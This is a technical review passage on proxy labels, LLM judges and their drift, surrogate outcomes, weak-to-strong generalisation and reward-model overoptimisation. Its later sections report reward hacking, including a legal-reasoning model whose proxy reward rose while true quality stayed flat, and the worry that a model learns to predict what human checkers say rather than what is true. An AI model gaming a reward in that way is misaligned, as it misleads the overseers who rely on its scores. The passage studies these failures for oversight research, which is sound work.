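The recommended 50 to 200 labels would therefore reliably detect gaps of about 0.12 with 50 labels and 0.06 with 200. That is enough to catch a deliberately unhelpful system, but leading models often differ by less. Testing several systems also requires a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare. With the threshold that Landesberg and Narayan used for four systems, the first and third figures in the table rise to about 11 and 400.

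A system that passes may therefore still have a sizeable bias. If 100 gold labels give an average residual of 0.02, the 95% interval for the mean residual runs from about −0.04 to 0.08. The system passes because the interval includes zero, but the bias could plausibly be as large as 0.08. A safer rule is to decide beforehand how much error is tolerable and to reuse the calibration only if the whole interval lies within that limit. With a tolerance of 0.05, even a perfectly calibrated judge would need about 380 gold labels for an 80% chance of passing. This rule requires positive evidence that the proxy is still valid, which seems right when the decision is important.

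### Violations that ruin intervals but escape detection

In September 2026, Chen published a comparison of seven estimators that measures this problem in eleven kinds of simulated online experiment, with up to 2,000 repetitions of each. The most informative contrast is between the surrogate index, which assumes statistical surrogacy, and PPI++, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

When surrogacy held and 20% of 10,000 users had gold labels, the index was clearly more accurate. For a true effect of 0.15, its typical error was 0.024, compared with 0.051 for PPI++ and 0.071 for the gold labels alone. Chen then let part of the treatment's effect bypass the surrogate, and tested for this by checking whether the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain.

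| Share of the effect that bypasses the surrogate | Coverage, surrogate index | Coverage, PPI++ | Datasets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 96% | 14% |
| 40% | 2% | 96% | 63% |

As more of the effect bypasses the surrogate, the index's coverage falls below 90% before the test flags half of all datasets. Chen calls the range between these two points the detection-damage gap. With 10,000 users, the gap runs from 9% to 37% of the effect bypassing the surrogate. With 100,000 users, it runs from 3% to 16%.

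The gap exists because intervals are more sensitive to bias than tests are. Coverage drops below 90% when the bias is about two thirds of the index's standard error. The test flags half of all datasets only when the bias is about twice the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, which is larger than the index's standard error because PPI++ is less precise than the index. More data shrinks both standard errors at the same rate, so a larger experiment can detect smaller violations, but smaller violations also push the coverage of its narrower intervals below 90%.

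The Hillstrom email experiment falls in this range. The surrogate was a visit to the shop's website and the gold outcome was a purchase. Among visitors, 6.4% of those who had received an email bought something, compared with 5.4% of those who had not. The surrogate index assigns both groups the same purchase rate, and ignoring this one-point difference was enough to cause the 25% bias reported earlier, which the test usually failed to detect. PPI++ had a bias of under 2% and coverage of 97%, but its typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of the gold labels alone, so the proxy added very little.

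The Criteo data, from a much larger advertising experiment, show the same pattern. Among visitors to the advertiser's site, the conversion rate was 6.4% for users in the advertising group and 5.1% for the rest. Chen drew samples of different sizes and hid 80% of the outcomes in each.

| Users | Coverage, surrogate index | Coverage, PPI++ | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 90% | 27% |
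| 30,000 | 66% | 85% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 94% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 95% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| 3,000,000 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

The index underestimated the effect by 44% to 50% at every sample size. At 300,000 users, its intervals never contained the true effect, yet the test still failed to detect the problem about four times in five. Few companies run experiments with three million users, so most could not rely on this test to detect it.

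### Where PPI++ fails

PPI++ can also fail. In the Criteo table, its coverage was only 85% with 30,000 users because conversions are so rare. A sample of that size includes about 900 users who have gold labels and saw no advertising, and on average fewer than two of them convert. The usual interval formula relies on averages over many events, and no correction to the proxy can make up for having so few.

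A more serious failure occurs when the gold labels are not a random sample. In a real experiment, long-term outcomes are known only for the users who joined first. Chen simulated an experiment in which the treatment's direct effect grew over the enrolment period. With gold labels from the earliest 20% of users, PPI++ underestimated the average effect by 34% and its coverage fell to 57%, compared with 95% when the labels came from a random 20%. The surrogate index had zero coverage in both cases.

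In another simulation, the mix of users changed during enrolment but the relation between surrogate and outcome did not. The index did better there, with a bias under 1%, compared with 5% for PPI++ and 47% for the early users' gold labels alone. So neither the index nor PPI++ is safer against every kind of change.

The index can also be better for deciding what to launch. In simulated portfolios of 200 small experiments where surrogacy held, a company that launched every significantly positive change would miss 40% of the possible gain using the index and 74% using PPI++. When Chen added a few experiments in which the surrogate indicated the wrong direction of effect, the loss rose to 55% with the index and hardly changed with PPI++.

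If the labels are random and gold events are not too rare, Chen recommends choosing PPI++ in advance as the main analysis and reporting the index alongside it. The test can give a reason to distrust the index, but not a reason to trust it. Blending the two estimates according to the test result does not solve this problem, as the blend still had a bias of 11% on the email data.

### Meta's four levels of checks

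A single test covers only one way for a proxy to fail. The proxymate software that Darmon and colleagues built at Meta has 46 checks on four levels:

- Representativity. Do the cases with gold labels resemble the target population? If not, can weights correct the difference without relying on a few extreme cases?
- Unit. Does the proxy agree with the gold label in individual cases?
- Estimate. Within one population, does the proxy give the same average or treatment effect as the gold label, with an interval that contains the gold estimate?
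- Domain. Does the relation between proxy and gold estimates hold across past experiments, periods or regions? With fewer than five of these, the software warns that the answer is unreliable.

Representativity should be checked before anyone trusts a corrected estimate, as the scam case described earlier illustrates. One candidate proxy put the share of scam accounts at 13.9%. Prediction-powered inference lowered this to 10.7%, but the reweighted expert labels suggested about 3.0%. The correction was poor because it assumed that the review queue represented the whole platform.

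Darmon and colleagues describe six applications. Four ended with a proxy in use, and one of these supports about 7,000 experiments a year. In the other two, the scam case and one about the quality of advertisements, the team rejected every candidate, so the checks are evidently not a formality. The rejection in the advertising case stopped Meta from training a personalisation model on biased outcomes. However, we cannot tell from six cases reported by the software's developers how often the checks approve a bad proxy. Many of the pass marks are also conventions, such as treating a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations between two samples as negligible.

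### When a correction adds error

Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting a proxy can make an estimate worse. Let φ be the proxy's bias, σ the standard deviation of Y − S, n the number of gold labels and N the number of proxy labels. The mean squared errors are

without correction: φ² + Var(S)/N
with correction: σ²/n + Var(S)/N

The correction therefore helps only if the bias exceeds σ/√n in size. With a σ of 0.3 and 100 gold labels, this threshold is 0.03. Below it, the noise in the correction adds more error than correcting the bias removes.

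The theorem is correct but hard to apply because φ is unknown. Suppose the bias is 0.05. Ignoring the small term for the proxy labels, correcting for this bias would reduce the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0009. But a test with 100 gold labels would detect the bias only about 38% of the time, so an analyst who corrects only after a significant result will usually leave the bias uncorrected.

The theorem also concerns only the size of the error, not interval coverage. With a bias of 0.01, the uncorrected estimate has the smaller squared error, but a confidence interval from a million proxy labels would almost never contain the true value, as with Judge 1's verdicts. Skipping the correction can therefore be sensible when only a point estimate is needed, but a valid interval usually requires it.

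### Has the system changed, or the judge?

A proxy that passes a validity test today may fail it next month. Companies often have a judge score a product's answers continuously and investigate when the average score falls. The judge is usually a model that another company hosts and can update without notice, so a lower average may mean that the product got worse or that the judge became stricter.

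*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the system by using a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, called anchors. The current judge regrades one anchor after every few new answers. Changes to the system cannot alter the anchors or their human grades, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades changes, the judge must have changed. The procedure attributes the drift to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm or within a set number of answers after it, and otherwise to the system.

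Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely, because an ordinary test at the 5% level can raise one each time someone runs it. When Li repeated such a test after every new anchor grade, it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets. For each grading criterion, two imaginary gamblers start with one unit of money each. One bets that the judge has become stricter, and the other bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, the level that triggers an alarm. Five criteria require ten gamblers, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often anyone checks the results. In the experiments, the false alarm rate was about 3%.

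Li tested the method on two real changes to the judge, using 200 anchors and streams of 1,200 chatbot answers. The first change replaced the judge with a newer Gemini model, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. The method detected this in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on a second dataset of text summaries. The second change instructed the judge to grade more strictly. The method correctly attributed this change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs; in the other ten, it attributed the change to the system. On the summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the attribution was correct in every run.

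These results depend on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, a large artificial change in the judge set off the main alarm long before the anchor alarm, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

A "judge" verdict also does not rule out a problem with the system. In half of the 120 runs with stricter instructions, the system had also got worse, but Li counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs because the judge's scores could no longer be trusted. A team that gets this verdict still has to recalibrate the judge and then check the system again.

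### Judges that meet newer models

Anchors cannot reveal a problem that arises while the judge stays the same. Because the anchors are old answers, a judge may still grade them well while misjudging a new model's answers. The anchor check would not trigger an alarm, and any drop in scores would look like a decline in product quality.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this for judges trained specifically for grading. Each judge had to pick the right answer from a pair, one right and one wrong, that the same model had written to the same question. The answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges on the older models' answers, using three methods for each. All nine of the resulting judges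 were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

The mismatch between training and use seems to account for at least part of the judges' loss of accuracy on newer answers. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, but if that were the only cause, judges trained on the newer answers should be more accurate on the older ones. In eight of nine cases they were less accurate on the older ones. Retraining on newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

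On older answers, the retrained judges did nearly as well as judges trained on those answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher. Training on older answers first and then on newer ones gave the most balanced results. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training, so a new set of questions is a reason to test a judge again even if the models have not changed.

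These losses are modest, and the models are now old. But a loss of a few points matters on the newest models, because evaluators are comparing systems that are only a few points apart.

### Monitoring with new gold labels

The surest protection against both kinds of change is to collect new gold labels regularly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few gold labels from each period to correct a larger number of proxy labels from the same period. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the model's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. As with Li's method, the chance of a false alarm stays below a fixed level however long the monitoring lasts.

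This guarantee holds no matter how bad the proxy is, because each period has its own correction. A judge that gets worse between periods only makes the estimates less precise, which delays the alarm.

Averaging over the whole period since deployment can also delay detection. Suppose a model works well for 100 weeks and then its error rate rises by 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, the average since deployment does not exceed the limit for another 100 weeks, even if every label is a gold label. A team that needs to notice sudden failures would have to restart the average regularly or monitor a shorter period, and allow for the extra false alarms from repeated restarts.

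## Training a model on a weaker model's labels

Developers also train models on proxy labels, and label errors affect training differently from estimation. A prevalence estimate adds up all the labels, so any imbalance between false alarms and misses biases the estimate. A classifier, however, only has to learn which label is more common for each kind of case.

Suppose a platform wants a classifier that finds harmful posts, which make up 10% of all posts and can always be identified from their text. Labeller 1 mislabels a random 20% of posts. Labeller 2 mislabels 10%, but its errors follow a pattern. It misses every sarcastic threat (5% of posts) and flags every post that quotes abuse to criticise it (another 5%).

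| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80% | 90% |
| Estimated share of harmful posts (truly 10%) | 26% | 10% |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on many such labels | 100% | 90% |

Labeller 1 is useless for estimating the share of harmful posts because it wrongly flags 18% of posts. But it labels each kind of post correctly four times in five, so a classifier that learns the most common label for each kind is always right. Labeller 2's misses and false alarms cancel, so its estimate is exact. But a classifier trained on its labels learns to label sarcastic threats as harmless, and it misses half of all harmful posts however many labels it is trained on.

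### Which label errors a classifier can ignore

Let η(x) be the chance that a case with features x has a positive gold label, and η̃(x) the chance that it has a positive proxy label. If the labeller flips the gold label with probability r(x), whichever label that is, then

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2r(x)) × (η(x) − ½)

The best classifier predicts yes when η(x) is above ½. If r(x) is below ½, the probabilities of a yes under the proxy and gold labels are on the same side of ½, so the same classifier is best for both. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that this is true even if flips are more common for some kinds of cases than others.

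Training can remove a labeller's errors, but it can also amplify them when the labeller is wrong more than half the time on some type of input. For example, if a labeller gets 60% of sarcastic posts wrong, a classifier that learns its labels well will get all of them wrong.

Unequal error rates cause a milder problem. If a labeller catches 60% of harmful posts and never flags a harmless one, η̃(x) is 0.6 × η(x). A classifier trained on these labels flags a post only when the true chance of harm exceeds 83%. It still ranks posts correctly, so lowering its cut-off from 50% to 30% solves the problem. However, one must know the error rates to choose the new cut-off.

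In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) compare η(x), the probability that the gold label is 1 at input x, with η̃(x), the same probability for the proxy label. They measure how much of the signal remains at x by the ratio of η̃(x) − ½ to η(x) − ½, which they set to zero when the two have opposite signs. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the ratio is 0.6 everywhere, and their error bounds imply that a classifier needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. This is often worthwhile when proxy labels are cheap. Where the ratio is zero, more proxy labels do not help. If such inputs make up a share ε of the population, then in the worst case any method that uses only proxy labels has an error rate at least ε/2 higher than that of the best classifier.

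They also prove that ignoring the label errors during training is close to the best possible approach in the worst case. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) reach a similar conclusion and add that learning reliably from proxy labels requires gold labels or strong assumptions about the data.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that a student model trained on a weaker teacher's labels usually becomes better than the teacher, even though a language model's errors are rarely random and might be expected to hold the student to the teacher's level. They called this effect weak-to-strong generalization. They were studying how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, as part of their work at OpenAI, and used a weak model in place of the human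 supervisor.

Their experiments have three steps. They train a small model on gold labels and have it label new cases, then train a large model on those labels, and finally train the same large model on gold labels to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − teacher's accuracy)

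In one test the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A much stronger vision model reached 74.9% with gold labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own gold-label accuracy, a PGR of 42%. A smaller student had a higher PGR of 58%, but it reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with gold labels. A high PGR can therefore mean that there was only a small gap to recover.

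The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. That task matters most in practice because developers use such preference models to train chatbots.

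Burns and colleagues could often raise these figures, though no method worked in every setting. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and strongest student. For small students, this method did slightly worse than plain training. On chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous model's labels, improved the results.

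Longer training can also make a student worse. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but Burns and colleagues needed gold labels to find the peak.

### When a student corrects its teacher and when it copies

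Burns and colleagues used artificial teachers to show that two teachers with the same accuracy can produce students with very different accuracy. A student that could reproduce the teacher's predictions exactly gained little over the teacher, but when they replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for this, building on earlier theory. It applies to a student that fits a linear model on a fixed set of features by least squares. Split the teacher's error into a part that such a model can reproduce and a part that it cannot. With plenty of data,

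teacher's squared error = reproducible part + remaining part
student's squared error = reproducible part + A

where A is the error the student would make even with gold labels. The student copies every error it can express in its own features and filters out the rest, so it beats the teacher when the remaining part is larger than A. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and A is 2. If the student can reproduce only 1 of the 5, its error is 3 and training has helped. If it can reproduce 4, its error is 6 and it is worse than its teacher.

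No amount of unlabelled data can show which of these has happened. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same cases, teachers' labels and trained students, but different unseen gold labels. Training on one teacher's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. Some gold labels resolve the question, and the number needed depends on how much the available information leaves undetermined, not on the size of the student. Li and Cai also show that the most accurate teacher may not be the best one to learn from, because a student does better with a less accurate teacher if it filters out most of that teacher's errors.

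*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) approaches the same question by looking at complementary knowledge, meaning what the student or the teacher knows that the other does not. If a student would be right 60% of the time by itself and its teacher 70%, this knowledge can bring the student to 75%. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make strongly correlated errors, which limits this gain because a teacher and student that share a mistake cannot correct it.

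The formula suggests that a more capable student might copy more of the teacher's errors, since richer features can reproduce more of them. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often. This is encouraging, though their models had never learned to predict a smaller model's answers. When the researchers added the teacher's label to the text of each question, which made copying trivial, the average PGR fell from about 20% to almost zero. When training included the reward for confidence, it fell from about 80% to 5%. Human errors may be similarly easy to predict for models trained on vast amounts of human writing.

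Recent methods try to pass on less of the teacher's error. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate model on labelled cases to predict which of the teacher's labels are reliable, and trains the student only on those. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping the labels in which the teacher was most confident, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. Any such filter may leave the student with few hard cases, because the cases a weak teacher gets right are mostly easy. *Allspark* (2026) instead compares a weak model before and after training and transfers only the difference to the strong model. The student then need not imitate the weak model's overall behaviour, including mistakes that the training did not cause.

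### Teachers that label unfamiliar cases

In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the teacher had learned from the same population as the cases it labelled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) instead trained the teacher on gold labels from a source population and had it label cases from a target population. This teacher was like a radiologist labelling scans from an unfamiliar machine. They both trained and tested the student on the target population.

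The experiment used ordinary photographs as the source and 19 kinds of corrupted photograph, such as blurred or snowy ones, as the targets. On ordinary photographs, the student recovered most of the gap. On 11 of the 19 corrupted sets, it was less accurate than its teacher, by at most about two percentage points. The teacher labeled only 4% to 23% of the images in those 11 sets correctly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that students stop improving on a teacher whose labels are mostly wrong than that they become dangerous under shift.

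The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each. The training label for a case is the weighted average of the teachers' predictions, where the weights add up to one.

- The student starts with equal weights and sees only cases on which all the teachers agree.
- Training then moves to all the cases and alternates between two updates. One fits the student to the weighted labels, and the other shifts weight towards the teachers whose labels best match the student's current predictions.

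Neither update uses gold labels from the target, yet the most accurate teacher usually ended up with the largest weight. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the best teacher's predictions resemble the average of all the teachers. This assumption is plausible for their main experiments, where the teachers differed only in their random starting points. If most of the teachers shared a mistake, the procedure would favour the ones that made it.

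The table shows accuracy in three image tasks with natural shifts. The teachers are versions of AlexNet.

| Task and shift | Teacher | Student of one teacher | Three teachers, equal weights | Three teachers, learned weights | Student with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
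| Land use from satellites, later period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

A student trained on one teacher's labels recovered 2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 61% for the same pair of models on ordinary photographs. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improves the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 55% over the best alternative, but this is a relative gain, from 10% to 16%. Accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

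Results varied more on text. When the models rated product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, one student's PGR rose from 30% with a single teacher to 86% with RAVEN, though the whole gap was only 4.4 points. On American medical exam questions, labelled by teachers trained on Indian ones, the largest student's PGR rose only from 17.5% to 19%. Reweighting teachers evidently helps when at least one of them performs reasonably well on the new population, but it can't add knowledge that none of them has.

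### When the proxy's relation to the features changes

A student can also fail because the weak label means something different in the target population. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) calls this supervision drift and defines it as a change in the distribution of the weak label given the features.

Their example comes from experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that reduces the activity of chosen genes by cutting their RNA. No one had directly measured how well each cut worked, so the weak label was the change in each RNA molecule's level between day 2 and day 7 in one human cell line. The features were its levels on a single day. They kept the label fixed for about 252,000 molecules and changed only the source of the features. To check for leakage, they repeated the tests with stricter labels, calculated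 so that no molecule in the test contributed to its own label. The table gives results for ridge regression, a linear model.

| Test | R² | Rank correlation | R², stricter labels | Rank correlation, stricter labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell line, same day | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Trained on another cell line | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Trained on day 2, tested on day 7 | −0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

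Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the learned relation transfers between cell lines but not over time. The original labels support this, but with the stricter labels the transfer between cell lines fails too. How they built the label may also explain part of the failure over time. The label is the day-7 level minus the day-2 level, so a measurement that is too high on day 2 raises the feature and lowers the label, while one that is too high on day 7 raises both. The correlation between feature and label would therefore change between the two days even if the biology stayed the same.

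The study also has no gold labels, so it can show that the weak label's relation to the features changed, but not that its relation to the truth did. The diagnostic it suggests is to compare the correlation between features and weak labels across settings. This needs no gold labels and can give early warning of trouble, but it would not detect a shift in which features and weak labels keep the same relation to each other while both lose their connection to the gold label.

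### The shift that training itself causes

In all these cases something outside the training process changed the population, but training a model to score well on a proxy also changes it. The proxy is usually a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and can then score any answer. As training shifts the model towards high-scoring answers, the model also produces more answers that the reward model overrates.

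A high agreement rate offers little protection. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score from a reward model, which scores all other answers correctly. In a random sample, the reward model is right 99.9% of the time. The developer uses best-of-n, which means generating n answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated | Chance that the kept answer is worthless |
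|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% |

A classifier trained on these scores would barely notice such rare errors, but a search for the highest score finds them.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first systematically measured how optimising against a proxy reward affects the gold score. They used a large reward model to supply the gold scores because human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices between responses to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

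They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimising and β is the rate at which that benefit erodes. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is largest, at 1.0, with about 150 generated answers, and falls to about 0.66 with 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data slowed the decline.

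Gao and colleagues think the gold score declines mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model will keep rewarding length after the answers have become too long. Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score rises half a point for each extra proxy point and never falls.

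The harm from a proxy's errors depends on which outputs it misjudges as well as on the size of the errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example of two proxies with the same largest error. One overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, and optimising against it raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before it drops to 0.40. The other overrates an output that is already common, and even a limited search against it reduces the true reward to 0.04. Keeping a model close to its starting point therefore doesn't protect against errors on outputs that are already common.

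### How much optimisation a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model in which gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain in gold score is subject to two limits.

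- A model whose answers have moved by a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed roughly that of picking the best of 2M random draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)).

The smaller limit applies, so the useful amount of optimisation K grows only with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n, it is therefore worth generating about twice as many answers when there are twice as many labels. The achievable gain grows much more slowly. By this rule, the gain rises by only about 40% when the number of comparisons increases from 600 to 300,000.

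Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57%. The slow growth of the peak score with M is therefore well established, but the exact formula is less certain. Because the gold scores came from a model, the experiment did not test for errors in human judgement.

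The gold score may not rise at all, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way. Collecting new human labels on the model's current answers and retraining the reward model slows the decline, because it moves the source population closer to the target, but each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues had predicted this. Under their simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the gold score, so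 going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

### Cases no person can label

Developers most want to use weak labels where gold labels do not exist, such as when training a model on problems that no expert can solve. But they can test the method only on cases that people can label, which are either easier cases or past ones whose answers have since become known.

Tests on checkable cases can expose a bad method. If a student model copies its teacher's mistakes on easy cases, there is no reason to trust it on hard ones. The tests can also compare methods and show how performance changes as cases get harder. But the results carry over to harder cases only if the relation between labels and truth stays the same. Reweighting the gold sample cannot correct for a change in that relation, because the sample contains no hard cases. Suppose people can check 90% of cases,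 and a model is right on 98% of those. The checked cases then establish only that its overall accuracy is between 88.2% and 98.2%.

Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, so label errors did not affect the results. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, often up to a difficulty rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. An evaluator who could check solutions only up to 1500 would have seen improvement at every level they checked and might have wrongly expected it to continue.

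A different weakness of past cases is that the model's training data may have included the answers or close variants. That would make the model's knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no person has written down. The AlexNet test only partly addresses this concern. Its student models had learned from images without labels and still outperformed their teacher, but people could already name the objects in those images.

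The hardest possibility to rule out is that a model has learned to predict what a human checker would say instead of what is true. The two give the same answers on cases that people label correctly, so a test can distinguish them only on cases where the supervisors make mistakes and someone else knows the truth. Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren supervise today's strongest models, with adults providing the gold labels. This would replace a small model's errors with human ones, but we would still have to assume that experts make the same kinds of mistakes on problems too hard for them as children do on ordinary problems.
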